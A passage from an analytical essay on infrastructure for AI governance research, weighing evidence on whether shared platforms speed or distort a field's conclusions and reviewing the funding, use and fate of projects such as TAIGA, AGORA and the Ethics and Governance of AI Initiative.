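A platform that lists who is working on what might even encourage researchers to trade quality for speed, because they would learn whether they have rivals. Hill and Stein asked structural biologists how long they would take to finish an imaginary project. Those who read that another team was almost certainly working on something similar answered 11 months on average, and those who read that they were probably alone answered 17. The first group also planned slightly fewer checks. Only 309 of about 3,000 people replied, and they might act differently on a real project. But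 more than 8,000 researchers in other fields answered the same questions, and those told of a rival planned to finish sooner in every field, including social psychology.

Whether they would rush depends on what they lose by coming second. In structural biology the loss is smaller than many scientists fear: Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that beaten teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish, although the winners got more attention. In policy work it may be smaller still, because a regulator can use two good submissions on the same rule. Racing also requires people to agree on which projects are worth winning, and Muehlhauser found that veterans of AI governance agreed on very little. Researchers who discover a rival could also divide the work between them, which is what a platform's builder would hope for. The survey didn't ask about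 that. (Some models of science raise a separate worry, that closer communication can make a whole field less accurate.)

BITNET, the cancelled conference and the Harvard experiment all predate AI models that can search and summarise a literature. A researcher can now use one to look for published papers on AI licensing before deciding whether to open an archive, so an index of public documents saves less time unless it is more complete or more accurate than the model's results. These models are much less able to replace an archive of private drafts, which they can't access, or an introduction from a colleague who knows that two people should talk.

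## When closer coordination makes a field's answers worse

Helping researchers find each other's work is useful only if the work is sound. If one persuasive but mistaken memo leads forty people to drop a line of research, the field would have been better off if fewer of them had read it. Philosophers of science have explored this danger in computer simulations, and other researchers have looked for it in experiments with volunteers. Critics of AI safety make a similar argument about the field's social ties, since so many people in it know each other, read the same forums and depend on the same funders.

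### How shared evidence can mislead everyone

The philosopher Kevin Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) uses a model from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Researchers choose between an old method, whose success rate everyone knows, and a new one that may be better or worse. They start with different beliefs about the new method. In each round, every researcher uses the method they think is better, then sees their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with. They revise their beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, before the next round.

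Using the old method produces no evidence about the new one. If everyone gives up the new method in the same round after a run of unlucky results, they will never get the evidence that could change their minds.

Suppose three analysts want AI companies to report accidents promptly. They know that 50% of companies do so under the existing rule, option A. Under a new rule, option B, 55% would, but the analysts don't know that. Each describes their belief about B's success rate with a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible rates whose shape depends on two numbers. The average of Beta(*a*, *b*) is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and after *s* successes and *f* failures the belief becomes Beta(*a* + *s*, *b* + *f*). All three analysts start at Beta(2,1), so they expect B to succeed about 67% of the time, and each tries it with ten companies.

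| Analyst | Successes in ten trials | Estimate from own trials | Choice if kept apart | Choice after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 4/13 = 31% | A | A |
| Second | 5 | 7/13 = 54% | B | A |
| Third | 6 | 8/13 = 62% | B | A |

Together they have seen 13 successes in 30 trials. If they pool these results, each ends up at Beta(15,18), an estimate of 15/33, or 45%. All three then abandon B and never find out that it was better, because nobody tries it again. If they don't pool, the second and third analysts carry on with B.

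The analysts reasoned correctly, since 45% is the right estimate given their starting belief and those 30 results. The results were unlucky, and pooling them misled all three analysts at once. Given B's true success rate, pooled results will lead all three to drop it about 23% of the time. An analyst working alone will drop it slightly more often, about 26% of the time, but all three will do so separately only about 2% of the time.

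Keeping the analysts apart works only if it lasts long enough and they then share their results. The first analyst has given up on B, and only results from the other two can change that. Suppose those two get average results in their next 20 trials combined, with 11 successes. If all three then pool everything, their estimate is 26/53, or 49%, and they still abandon B. If they wait for another 20 trials with 11 successes before pooling, the estimate is 37/73, just under 51%, and the first analyst returns to B.

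Zollman ran 10,000 simulations for each of several patterns of communication. In a complete network, everyone sees everyone else's results. In a cycle, researchers form a ring and each sees only the results of their two neighbors. Researchers in complete networks settled the question much faster, but those in cycles were more likely to settle on the better method. Zollman then tried every possible network of three to six people and found the same trade-off between speed and reliability. Philosophers call the greater reliability of sparsely connected networks the Zollman effect.

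### When the effect disappears

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulations with a wider range of numbers and found that the effect often vanished. In Zollman's version, the new method succeeded 50.1% of the time and the old one 50%, so they were very hard to tell apart. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials per round, the cycle's advantage was less than two percentage points when the new method succeeded 51% of the time, and there was no advantage at 52.5% or above.

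The effect also shrank as the groups grew, while the extra time it required increased. In groups of 100, with the success rates set back to Zollman's original values, complete networks found the better method 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average. Cycles found it every time but took 1,977 rounds.

The effect is therefore strongest when there are few researchers, they have little data, and the options are about equally good. The example of the three analysts has all these features. If each analyst had run 100 trials instead of ten, their pooled results would have had about a 4% chance of misleading them, instead of 23%.

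Rosenstock and colleagues also point out that it would be odd to respond to a shortage of data by sharing less of it. Researchers could share everything and still agree to keep testing both options, or not to drop either until they have a certain amount of evidence. The three analysts could have pooled their results safely if they had first committed to a few hundred trials of B.

Experiments with people have produced conflicting results. *Collaborative learning in networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012) reports 256 web-based experiments in which groups of 16 people worked on a complex problem and shared information through different networks. The well-connected groups did better, even though earlier researchers had expected this kind of problem to favour sparsely connected ones.

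*Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) found that groups of data scientists reached better solutions when members saw fewer of each other's results. In the experiment, 180 data scientists chose the variables for statistical models, such as one that predicted a company's weekly sales. In half the groups, participants could see the best solutions anyone had found. In the other half, they could see only the solutions of four neighbours. After the first of 15 rounds, the average solution in the well-connected groups was 69% better than in the sparse groups. But by the end, the sparse groups had found the better solution in all eight trials, by 20% on average. In the well-connected groups, 64% of participants had immediately copied the best solution available, so most of them then tried to improve on the same solution.

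Participants could copy a solution but couldn't discuss it, and the software rejected any change that made a person's own score worse. These restrictions suited the theory Brackbill and Centola were testing, but they left out much of what researchers do for each other. *Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) includes some of that help in a simulation. Its simulated researchers have different skills, and they can either copy a colleague's solution or ask what the colleague would try next in their position. Sparse networks found better solutions when the researchers mostly copied, but complete networks did better when they mostly asked for help.

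It also matters whom people copy. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) showed that this could produce both of the conflicting results. Well-connected groups did better when their members copied the most common solution, and sparse groups did better when their members copied the best performer. If the three analysts had voted, they would have kept B by two to one, even though their pooled data counted against it.

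So the risk depends on whether people use a platform to copy conclusions, for example by adopting the one in the most admired memo on AI licensing, or to collaborate on arguments. Someone who posts half an argument and asks a lawyer and an engineer how they would continue it benefits from reaching as many people as possible.

### When nobody can run the trial

AI governance has some of the features that make the Zollman effect likely. The field is small, and only a handful of its 500 or so staff may be working on any one question, such as who should pay for damage done by an AI agent. Evidence also arrives slowly because a law can take years to have measurable effects.

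Evidence about disasters is even scarcer. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2025 paper on the uses of evidence in AI regulation, points out that many systems work normally for a long time before they fail. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before breaking up on its tenth launch in 1986. An AI safety rule that allowed a disaster on one occasion in 50 would have an 83% chance of getting through its first nine occasions without one. Telling more people about those nine successes would make more people confident in the rule without making it any safer.

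The model fits AI governance poorly in other respects. Zollman assumes that everyone knows how well the old option works, which he acknowledges could cause concern, but nobody knows how well AI companies' existing voluntary commitments work. He also notes that the researchers in his model get stuck because their own choices determine what evidence they see, whereas in AI governance, governments carry out most of the trials. The EU will learn something about its AI law even if every researcher in Washington has given up on that approach. Researchers can still cause a milder version of the problem if they all stop developing a proposal and no government has a usable draft of it.

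The biggest difference is that governance researchers mostly exchange judgements, whereas the researchers in Zollman's model exchange results. If five memos argue for urgent licensing and all rely on the same forecast, a reader who treats them as five pieces of evidence will be much too confident. Repetition can also be persuasive in itself. A platform makes it easier to read all five memos, but also to notice that they share a source and to point out errors in the forecast. Zollman's model leaves out this kind of criticism, which is one of the main reasons to share a draft.

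The Zollman effect is a weak reason to limit sharing in AI governance and a better reason to keep some people working on unpopular proposals. Zollman later found, in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2009), that a group can keep exploring several options either by limiting information or by having members with extreme beliefs. When a group does both, its members never stop disagreeing. The disagreement that Muehlhauser found among the field's veterans suggests that AI governance may already have enough stubborn people. Limiting what they share could stop them from ever agreeing, and Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that slow consensus on a successful theory also does harm.

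A deadline strengthens the case for sharing. Brackbill and Centola's well-connected groups were ahead at first, and a regulator whose consultation closes in June needs the best answer available by then. Researchers preparing for a treaty that may be ten years away have time to explore different approaches separately.

Sharing may also protect a field from people with an interest in the answer. Rosenstock and colleagues mention a model by Holman and Bruner in which some members only try to win the others over to their own view. In that model, the well-connected groups did better. AI governance may resemble this model more than Zollman's, because AI companies have a large financial interest in how governments regulate them and employ some of the people who study the question.

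### A field that agrees on its premises

In Zollman's model, people start with different beliefs and sharing makes those beliefs more alike. A community can also lack variety from the start because of how it attracts and trains its members. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024), Ahmed and colleagues argue that this matters for judging AI safety researchers' claims. They describe how people interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible), longtermism (the view that the long-term future should be a priority) and existential risk merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

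Ahmed and colleagues examined the community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. They argue that community-building and research reinforce each other. They imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, discovers the forums, chooses a career because of what people write there, and later reads safety papers there in the evenings. Members of the community also work in AI companies, universities and policy organisations. If they share a mistaken assumption, a policymaker might hear it from all three and mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

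In an interview with Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed said that some computer science professors had accepted money from the FTX Future Fund without looking into its goals. The fund was the philanthropic arm of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that later went bankrupt. Ahmed also reported seeing forum posts that advised people not to mention a project's links to effective altruism. Ahmed called for the kind of disclosure that readers expect when the tobacco industry pays for research.

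The study gives good reasons to expect shared blind spots, but it describes a culture and doesn't measure whether the community's beliefs are less accurate than anyone else's. It also covers AI safety as a whole, and governance attracts more lawyers and political scientists than technical research does. The critics weren't free of the problem either. One of the special issue's editors said in the same interview that its contributors had reviewed each other's papers.

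Defenders can reply that the community disagrees a lot. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts about what they expected from AI, how to prevent a catastrophe and what mistakes the field had made. It found more division than outsiders tend to assume. The interviewer had asked the experts to give their own views rather than defer to others, which probably brought out more disagreement than they would show in ordinary work. But Muehlhauser's veterans disagreed without any such instruction.

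Both sides could be right, because people who share the same premises can still argue about tactics. Suppose someone posts a proposal to make companies register their largest training runs. Forty readers who all worry mainly about catastrophe might comment in detail on where to set the threshold without anyone asking whether the regulator has the staff to check the register. More discussion among the same people wouldn't help much.

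The missing people may be outside the field's preferred disciplines. In the survey and interviews reported in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), practitioners broadly agreed that research on human beings contributes to AI safety and ethics and is underused. But experts with technical backgrounds rated such methods as less useful and collaborated less across disciplines. If they make up most of a platform's first members, they could easily recruit more people like themselves.

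Insularity can also waste the effort that a platform is supposed to save. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes complaints from natural language processing researchers about newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. They say the newcomers pay too little attention to mainstream academic venues and so tend to reinvent existing methods. Governance researchers could similarly rediscover lessons that aviation or banking regulators learned decades ago, and an archive of the field's own drafts would not reveal the duplication.

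People inside the community answer that working with people they know is faster. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, told Transformer that an acquaintance who applies for a job doesn't need the vetting a stranger does. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. That delay is a good reason to post work on a forum instead of waiting for a journal, but a weaker reason to have only insiders read it, because an outsider with access could comment the same day.

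### When one funder can end a line of work

A dominant funder can cause a stronger version of the Zollman effect without persuading anyone. The second and third analysts can keep testing option B only if somebody pays them. If both depend on a funder who has read the pooled results and lost interest, the testing stops, whatever they believe about B. Researchers may also avoid a subject because they guess the funder won't like it, so the funder never hears the argument for it.

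*Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026) argues that concentration is best measured by how much grantees rely on each funder, rather than by simply counting funders. It says that Coefficient Giving gives at least ten times as much to AI safety as almost any other funder. Longview is one of the exceptions, as Coefficient gave about seven times as much as Longview in 2025, by Manifund's figures.

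Coefficient also argued, in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), that additional donors would help build a more effective coalition. The money that Manifund expects from the OpenAI Foundation in 2026 would make the field less dependent on Coefficient. But the foundation is tied to OpenAI, and researchers who study the company might hesitate to take the money.

A large funder can help, though. Individual researchers tend to work on whatever looks most promising to them, so an option that looks slightly worse may get nobody. A funder who sees the whole field can pay someone to keep working on that option, which is close to what Rosenstock and colleagues recommend. A dozen small funders with the same advisers and reading list might all drop it. It is therefore useful for grantmakers to ask how much money goes to people who disagree with them.

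### Candour and outside criticism

Closed platforms such as TAIGA involve a more direct trade-off. Researchers share different things when they know who is reading. In private, they can admit that a colleague's flagship proposal won't work, say which officials are likely to oppose a bill, or try out an idea that would be embarrassing in public. Some drafts also contain details that could help someone misuse an AI system.

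When research is shared only in a closed archive, outsiders can't correct its mistakes. For example, a memo on liability may circulate for a year before a practising lawyer reads it. If a public report then relies on the memo, readers can't check the memo's reasoning, and critics who already see the community as secretive have another reason to distrust the community.

Whoever controls admission also influences which criticisms the members hear. According to Transformer, a researcher who wants to join the AI Alignment Forum, a selective offshoot of the discussion site LessWrong, has to earn "significant trust" from existing members, for instance by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong. Working on alignment professionally is not enough. This keeps the discussion useful to specialists, most of whom would leave if they had to answer beginners' questions all day. But it also selects for people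 who like LessWrong, because a researcher who thinks the site's assumptions are wrong has little reason to spend months earning its members' trust.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) firmly opposes closed discussion. It treats the study by Ahmed and colleagues as evidence of a risk of monoculture, and proposes a code requiring researchers to share their research materials publicly, so that outsiders could check and challenge the claims of even a tight-knit group. That requirement would be sensible for a paper that recommends government action. But if it applied to every early draft, people would probably write fewer candid drafts or go back to sending them privately to friends.

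A closed archive should also be judged against private circulation, since an outside critic has no way to ask for a memo that is going round by email. The archive can be more open than that if it admits people by published criteria, including some who reject the field's usual premises. If it admits only friends of existing members, the same drafts spread faster among people who would mostly have seen them anyway.

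## What happened to infrastructure built for AI governance

### An archive with readers and no staff

TAIGA did not stay active long enough for anyone to learn whether its closed membership helped or harmed its members' judgement. Its founder, Corfield, wrote that more than 120 people used it each month while it had funding and support, but it later lost the people who ran it. That is a lot of users for a field that had about 500 people in 2025 and fewer when TAIGA was active. Some of the 120 were presumably students or technical researchers, so we can't calculate the exact share of the field that used it, but TAIGA seems to have passed the first test in the chain, which is whether researchers use the infrastructure at all.

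When Corfield appealed for donations in 2024, the site was still online but had no funding or staff. Corfield had paid to keep it up for more than six months while others tried and failed to raise money, and a backlog of access requests had built up. Corfield asked for at least $750 to cover technical costs and the fees of the organisation that handled TAIGA's money. Without that or a larger grant, Corfield would close the archive and delete its database in January 2025 for information security reasons.

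The appeal raised about $1,490, according to Manifund, which hosted it. That was nearly twice the minimum, so the stated condition for deleting the database was not met. It was too little to pay a director, but Corfield was discussing a new grant with the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which gave small grants to early-stage projects, to cover a new director for a year. The appeal's page has no record of a grant or a deletion.

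The sum is a poor guide to how much members valued the archive. Manifund was giving community members money to donate as they chose, and one former user would have given some to TAIGA but had put off applying for the money. A donor who called TAIGA a critical piece of infrastructure also disclosed that they might go to work there. Another donor, who had only heard about it secondhand, asked for usage statistics and examples of its impact. Corfield replied with the figure of 120, said there was no capacity to share more, and added that the site had made members more effective and efficient. A third commenter called the project nearly dead.

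There is fair evidence that people used TAIGA, and one user said it helped them find ideas. There is no evidence on whether any work came out sooner or reached an official.

The episode is more informative about costs. Keeping the site online cost hundreds of dollars. Staffing cost more because somebody had to check applicants, raise money and take responsibility for the security of other people's drafts. Unlike an ordinary website, which can run for a while with nobody in charge, a vetted archive can't admit anyone without staff, and its existing members have less reason to return each month.

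A comparable project did get funding, but narrowly. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), an account of the LTFF's grants, describes a grant of $99,330, including $66,000 for stipends, to Alignment Ecosystem Development. The nonprofit had built or maintained about 15 projects for the AI safety community, including a map of its organisations. The manager who investigated the application strongly supported it, but two others who examined it in detail were not convinced, and it was approved by a vote. Some managers feared that the nonprofit was taking on too many projects, and that newcomers who met the field through its websites might be unimpressed.

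Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, wasn't especially keen on any single project in the bundle. But Habryka had heard of many people whom the nonprofit had helped, and expected good infrastructure work to help in ways that are diffuse and hard to document. If that is right, infrastructure will tend to lose funding to projects with visible results, whatever its value. The LTFF leaned towards funding anything that one manager was very excited about, which helped here, but a project can't count on finding such a manager every year.

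### $23 million for a community

The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative had far more money. By 2017 it had raised $26 million, with $10 million each from the foundation Luminate and the technology investor Reid Hoffman, $5 million from the Knight Foundation and $1 million from the Hewlett Foundation. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab ran it jointly. Between 2017 and 2022 it awarded about $23 million to 39 grantees for 42 projects.

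The two centres received $14.5 million, or 62% of the awards. Another $8.1 million went to 29 grants that the Initiative's director and the two centres found through their own networks, and an open competition on AI and the news gave $750,000 to seven projects. The Initiative covered subjects including misinformation, face surveillance and bias in criminal justice, but did little on transformative AI. Much of the work was ordinary research, journalism or advocacy rather than shared infrastructure. The Initiative still belongs here because community building was one of its stated purposes and its funders paid for an outside evaluation, which TAIGA never had.

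Etulain, Barry and Horváth carried out that evaluation for the research firm Caribou Digital and published it in 2022. They reviewed more than 200 of the Initiative's documents, surveyed grantees and held 30 interviews. The Initiative had never written down a full theory of change, so the evaluators reconstructed one near the end of the funding and looked for evidence of each kind of result it implied.

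The grantees produced more than 250 publications and built or improved 21 software products. In the evaluators' random sample of 45 academic pieces, citation counts ranged from 0 to 985. About a third of the pieces had at least 100 citations, and nearly a third had five or fewer. That is a respectable record for research, but citations usually come from other researchers, so they are weak evidence of influence on policy.

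Of the 39 grantees, 14 (36%) gave examples of informing governments or companies, for instance by testifying or holding briefings. Ten (26%) linked their work to a specific change in policy or practice. Seven (18%) reported nothing beyond their outputs, but those seven had received only 6% of the money.

The links behind the 26% vary widely in strength. Amazon published an article that credited a paper by three researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute with shaping its tool for detecting bias in AI systems. This is about the strongest evidence one can expect for such a link, because the company that made the change named the cause. ACLU Massachusetts, a civil liberties group, used its grant to hire a policy lawyer and then, by its own count, won seven local bans on face surveillance. The grant clearly paid for the lawyer, but others also campaigned for the bans, and some might have passed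 anyway. Mozilla said its fellows had contributed to Twitter's ban on political advertising but acknowledged that direct attribution was difficult.

These effects came from a research team, an advocate and a group of fellows, and none depended on an archive, database or network that the whole field used. The Initiative's record is therefore better evidence for funding people who have a specific goal than for funding shared infrastructure.

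The Initiative's most successful piece of shared infrastructure was the conference now called ACM FAccT. With the Initiative's money, it grew from a small workshop attached to the main machine learning conferences into a separate annual meeting on fairness, accountability and transparency. One organiser told Etulain and colleagues that countless people had met there, found a shared interest and written a paper for the next year's meeting, often across disciplines. This account fits the evidence from the Harvard experiment and the cancelled political science conference, but it comes from an organiser of the event, and the papers took about a year.

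The same organisers had planned an annotated bibliography, which they thought the community needed in order to grow. Within the first year of the grant, it had become unnecessary and practically impossible because there were too many papers. When a field grows fivefold in three years, the work of keeping an index current grows with it, and the index may be most useful early on, when it is smallest.

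It is unclear whether all this produced a community. One person told the evaluators that it "definitely exists". Another saw a healthy field but thought that computer science and social science had not really come together. Nobody had defined the community at the outset, so there was no way to check who was right. The Initiative funded 39 organisations separately and made no official effort to connect its projects, which is a hard way to build a network. The two centres that shared the grant did not sustain a collaboration with each other.

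### What grantees' own reports can show

The 26% figure can't show whether the Initiative's money made a difference, because nobody followed a comparison group. Suppose the Initiative had turned down another 39 organisations that were just as good. If ten of those could also point to a policy change, the money made no difference by this measure, but if only two could, it made a large difference.

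Etulain and colleagues acknowledge that most of their examples of informing decision-makers were "offered or inferred, rather than explicitly measured". They think the true impact may be greater than reported, and they have some reason to think so. Technology companies rarely tell outsiders that their advice was useful, and some grantees had signed nondisclosure agreements or didn't want to endanger a relationship by discussing their impact.

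But the evaluation could also overstate the grantees' influence. Grantees were describing their achievements to evaluators their funder had hired, and people remember a meeting held before a law changed better than meetings that led to nothing. The evaluation first reports that ten grantees "linked" policy changes to their work, then a few lines later describes this as one grantee in four "catalyzing" change, though the evidence supports only the first description.

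It is also hard to tell how much of the field's growth the Initiative caused. The evaluators are certain that it fuelled the growth, and it must have done so in the narrow sense that its money paid for people and events. But they also found dozens of courses on AI ethics and governance at universities from Helsinki to Edinburgh, while most of the Initiative's own courses appeared to have stopped. With so many universities teaching the subject, a good part of the growth would probably have happened without the Initiative.

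Self-reports can show that a route from research to practice exists. For example, an academic paper on discrimination law can end up in a commercial product, and someone can ask Amazon how that happened. Self-reports are also more believable when they go against the speaker's interest, so the fact that seven grantees had nothing to report is among the firmer findings. But self-reports can't measure the size of an effect. The Initiative could have estimated one for its open competition by following the applicants it rejected as well as the seven it chose. It awarded the other 97% of the money without an open call, so there was no obvious comparison group.

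The evaluation also did not address speed. Its four categories cover whether people used the grantees' work, whether governments and companies learned from it, whether they changed anything, and whether a community formed, so a law passed in 2020 counts the same whether the grant brought it forward by two years or by a day.

### Public collections

AGORA, the dataset of AI laws and other governance documents, has lasted and grown. *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* (Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, 2024) reports that the dataset had just over 330 documents when it opened in July 2024. CSET now puts the number at more than 1,000.

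Its value depends on work that a single researcher would rarely do. Screeners search official sources and other people's lists for documents that deal directly and substantively with AI. An annotator then reads each document in full and decides which of 77 labels apply, such as whether it addresses bias or requires someone to evaluate an AI system. A second person also reads the document, and the two discuss any disagreement. If each of them took an hour per document, which is only a guess, 1,000 documents would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for one person.

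Arnold and colleagues gave 21 documents to two separate pairs of annotators and compared their labels. Agreement between the pairs was good overall, at 0.83 on a scale that corrects for chance and where 1 is perfect, but it fell as low as 0.43 for individual labels. Anyone counting how many laws mention a particular harm should therefore first check how reliable that label is.

At launch, AGORA covered US federal laws enacted between 2020 and 2023 most thoroughly. It leaves out laws older than modern machine learning, even when they apply to AI. For example, it excludes the Civil Rights Act of 1964 but would include a guidance document applying that act to discriminatory AI. A researcher unfamiliar with these limits who searched AGORA for rules against biased hiring software could underestimate how many the United States has.

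Other researchers have built on the dataset. The largest example is the MIT AI Risk Repository's mapping of more than 1,000 AGORA documents. CSET's site also carries a two-part analysis of 147 AI-related laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. TAIGA never published traceable use of this kind. However, this is use by insiders, as the MIT team worked with CSET on the mapping and is now an AGORA partner. Their work still counts as use (most papers that use biobanks also have a co-author from the biobank), but it doesn't show how much outsiders use the data. The only evidence that policymakers have drawn on the dataset is CSET's own statement that they have.

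AGORA's partners also matter because they share the finding, screening and labelling of new documents while CSET keeps hosting the site, so the collection doesn't depend on one team. Many earlier trackers of AI law seem to have done so. Arnold and colleagues surveyed them and found that many appeared to be "maintained inconsistently, if at all". Nobody has counted how many were abandoned, but the remark suggests that governance databases are often abandoned through neglect.

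The same appears to have happened to Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk and related subjects. According to a notice on the site, nobody has actively maintained it since May 2026. Its *Resources* page lists 21,638 sources, nearly all with a summary. About 77% come from two discussion sites, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and only 336 are in the government category. The list may still help someone who wants to know what the AI safety community has written. But a policy researcher using the site in December 2026 would find seven months of new law and new models missing, and would need to check every page they relied on.

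A collection that covers 21,638 sources can look finished, so readers can more easily overlook its age. TAIGA's members, by contrast, knew that it had stopped.

### A synthesis with governments behind it

The *International AI Safety Report* has survived even though the international AI summits that led to it have become less ambitious since the first, at Bletchley Park in 2023. The US and UK refused to sign the declaration at the 2025 Paris summit. The UK thought it did too little on governance and security, while the US thought it went too far towards regulation. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) counts the report among the few durable results of the summits. More than 100 experts wrote the 2026 edition, and more than 30 countries backed it.

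That backing gives the synthesis an advantage over an archive or a dataset, because the governments behind the report have already agreed to receive it. A researcher with a good memo still has to find an official who will read it. But reaching officials doesn't necessarily change what they do. The 2026 edition found that most frameworks for managing AI risk were still voluntary, that policymakers had little view of how companies identify and manage risks in practice, and that information sharing between developers and the firms around them was fragmented. Closing those gaps takes a law or an agreement with the companies, not just a report by experts.

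Wallsten argues that efforts to govern AI don't need better coordination, because the ideas they would coordinate around don't exist yet. People use "AI safety" for at least four different things, from technical research on AI systems' goals to the design of institutions, so they talk past each other in their reports and proposals. AGORA offers some support for this view, since its builders had to write their own labels because no widely accepted set existed. But it also counts against Wallsten's sharp division between coordination and developing ideas, because building a shared dataset is one way people work out common terms. AGORA's 77 labels are a modest vocabulary, and the MIT team has already extended it.

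### Funders and hosts that close

Wallsten also collects cases in which the host failed. In 2024, Oxford University closed the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied long-term risks. Wallsten treats the closure as an example of how exposed university centres are to institutional politics. The US government dismantled and repurposed its AI Safety Institute less than two years after creating it. McAleese's count includes its replacement, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so a table of organisations shows continuity even though outside partners had to deal with a change of mission.

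The two closures show that a prestigious host does not guarantee that infrastructure will last. A researcher choosing a home for a shared archive in 2023 might well have thought Oxford or the US government the safest available. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, though, and many university centres last for decades.

Funders of shared infrastructure can also close. EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* announces the end of the LTFF, from which TAIGA was seeking rescue funding. The fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. In *Closing the LTFF*, its outgoing head explains that the managers had other work they thought more valuable, and that many of the grants they liked best were legally complicated for the charity that housed the fund. Other grantmakers had also emerged, and the closure was not due to a shortage of money for AI safety.

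Even while the LTFF was open, it was not a steady source of funding. Zhang and colleagues report that its standard for approving grants rose at the end of 2022, when there was less money for such projects overall, and rose again several times because the fund was short of cash. The standard peaked around September 2023 and was back to its early 2023 level by the following spring. An infrastructure project whose grant ran out in September would have had to meet a higher standard than the same project six months later, for reasons unrelated to its users.

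EA Funds has opened a successor with a seed grant of about $1 million. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* says the fund will mainly support early-stage work, either new organisations or new ideas at existing ones, with grants typically below $150,000. An archive could get its first year of funding there. An archive seeking a fourth year of funding for the same work has a weaker claim, although a shared archive may be more useful in its fourth year than in its first because it has had time to collect material. The LTFF's managers are sending most of its remaining money through another scheme, Lightcone Commons, which expects to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round and has taken over almost all of the LTFF's applications where it had permission. Small projects can therefore still seek funding, but applicants have to start again with people who may not know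 them.

Some projects have outlived their first host or funder. DigiChina, which studies Chinese technology policy, began at the think tank New America with the Initiative's money, moved to Stanford and secured several years of funding from the Ford Foundation. CivilServant, which tests ways to reduce online harassment, moved from the MIT Media Lab to Cornell. The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, used its grant as seed money and had raised $25 million by the time the grant ended. Etulain and colleagues rightly present these as successes. Each project had a team with its own programme that a new host or donor could take on. TAIGA's main assets were its members' trust and their drafts, which are not easy to transfer to an unfamiliar host.

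AGORA's openness also helps, because anyone can download its contents in bulk. If CSET closed it tomorrow, its partners or anyone else could continue from a copy. The plan for TAIGA was to delete it, with good reason, because its members had not agreed to publication. Confidentiality made people willing to share drafts there, but it also prevented anyone else from preserving the archive.

Wallsten proposes a new research institution with about 14 scholars, a budget of about $12 million a year and an irrevocable endowment, so that no donor or university could end it. If it spent 4% of the endowment each year, it would need $300 million, more than ten times what the Initiative raised. It would also be hard to close if it turned out to be useless. A funder who expects transformative AI within a few years might reasonably prefer a five-year grant, which would cost less and wouldn't be permanent.

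### Which projects lasted and which left a trace

| Project | Recorded use | Best evidence of an effect | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAIGA | Over 120 users a month while funded | One user found helpful ideas there | No staff or funding by the 2024 appeal |
| Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative | Over 250 publications, some with hundreds of citations | Amazon credited a grantee's paper | Ended in 2022; several projects continued elsewhere |
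| ACM FAccT conference | Many submissions and attendees | Organiser's account of papers by people who met there | Continued after the grant |
| AGORA | MIT mapping and an analysis of 147 US laws | Those two studies; policy use only by the host's account | Growing, with three partner universities |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Backing from over 30 countries | None traced to a decision | New edition in 2026 |
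| Longterm Wiki | 21,638 sources indexed | None recorded | Unmaintained since May 2026 |

The projects that lasted had one or more established institutions behind them. Outsiders also did part of the work in the normal course of their own. Academics submit papers to a conference because they want to publish, and AGORA's partners label documents they plan to analyse. TAIGA and Longterm Wiki had less of this support. TAIGA's users had reasons to read, but a paid person had to admit each new user. With so few cases, the pattern could be a coincidence, or established institutions may have chosen the better projects.

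AGORA and the conference have lasted well, but the best evidence for them shows that they led to more research, not that they affected policy. The clearest effects in the record came from two things that weren't infrastructure, a paper that Amazon's engineers could apply and a lawyer's town-by-town campaign in Massachusetts. This is partly because some effects are easier to see. A ban is publicly announced, but a dataset that saved forty researchers a week each would not show up in any law. The shared projects may therefore have had effects that went unrecorded. Still, the lawyer's results aren't evidence for the dataset, and a funder who quotes the Initiative's 26% in support of a new platform is treating them as if they were.

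Most of these projects were supposed to save time, but there is almost no record of whether they did. Corfield wrote that TAIGA made its members more efficient, and CSET expects its partnership to speed up adding documents to AGORA. Neither gives a figure for how much sooner researchers finished their work.

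## Is research what policy is waiting for?

Even if a platform helped researchers finish sooner, policy would benefit only if a shortage of research were holding it back, and people who work on AI governance disagree about whether it is. Some say the field already has more good proposals than it can bring to officials, and that it lacks advocates to press for them. Wallsten thinks the proposals rest on concepts that nobody has worked out yet. Others expect officials to need far more technical detail as soon as they decide to act. The platform could be nearly useless or very valuable, depending on who is right.

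### Researchers and advocates

The argument that AI governance has too few advocates relies heavily on one estimate. In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small nonprofit that lobbied Congress for AI safety laws, estimated that US AI governance had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

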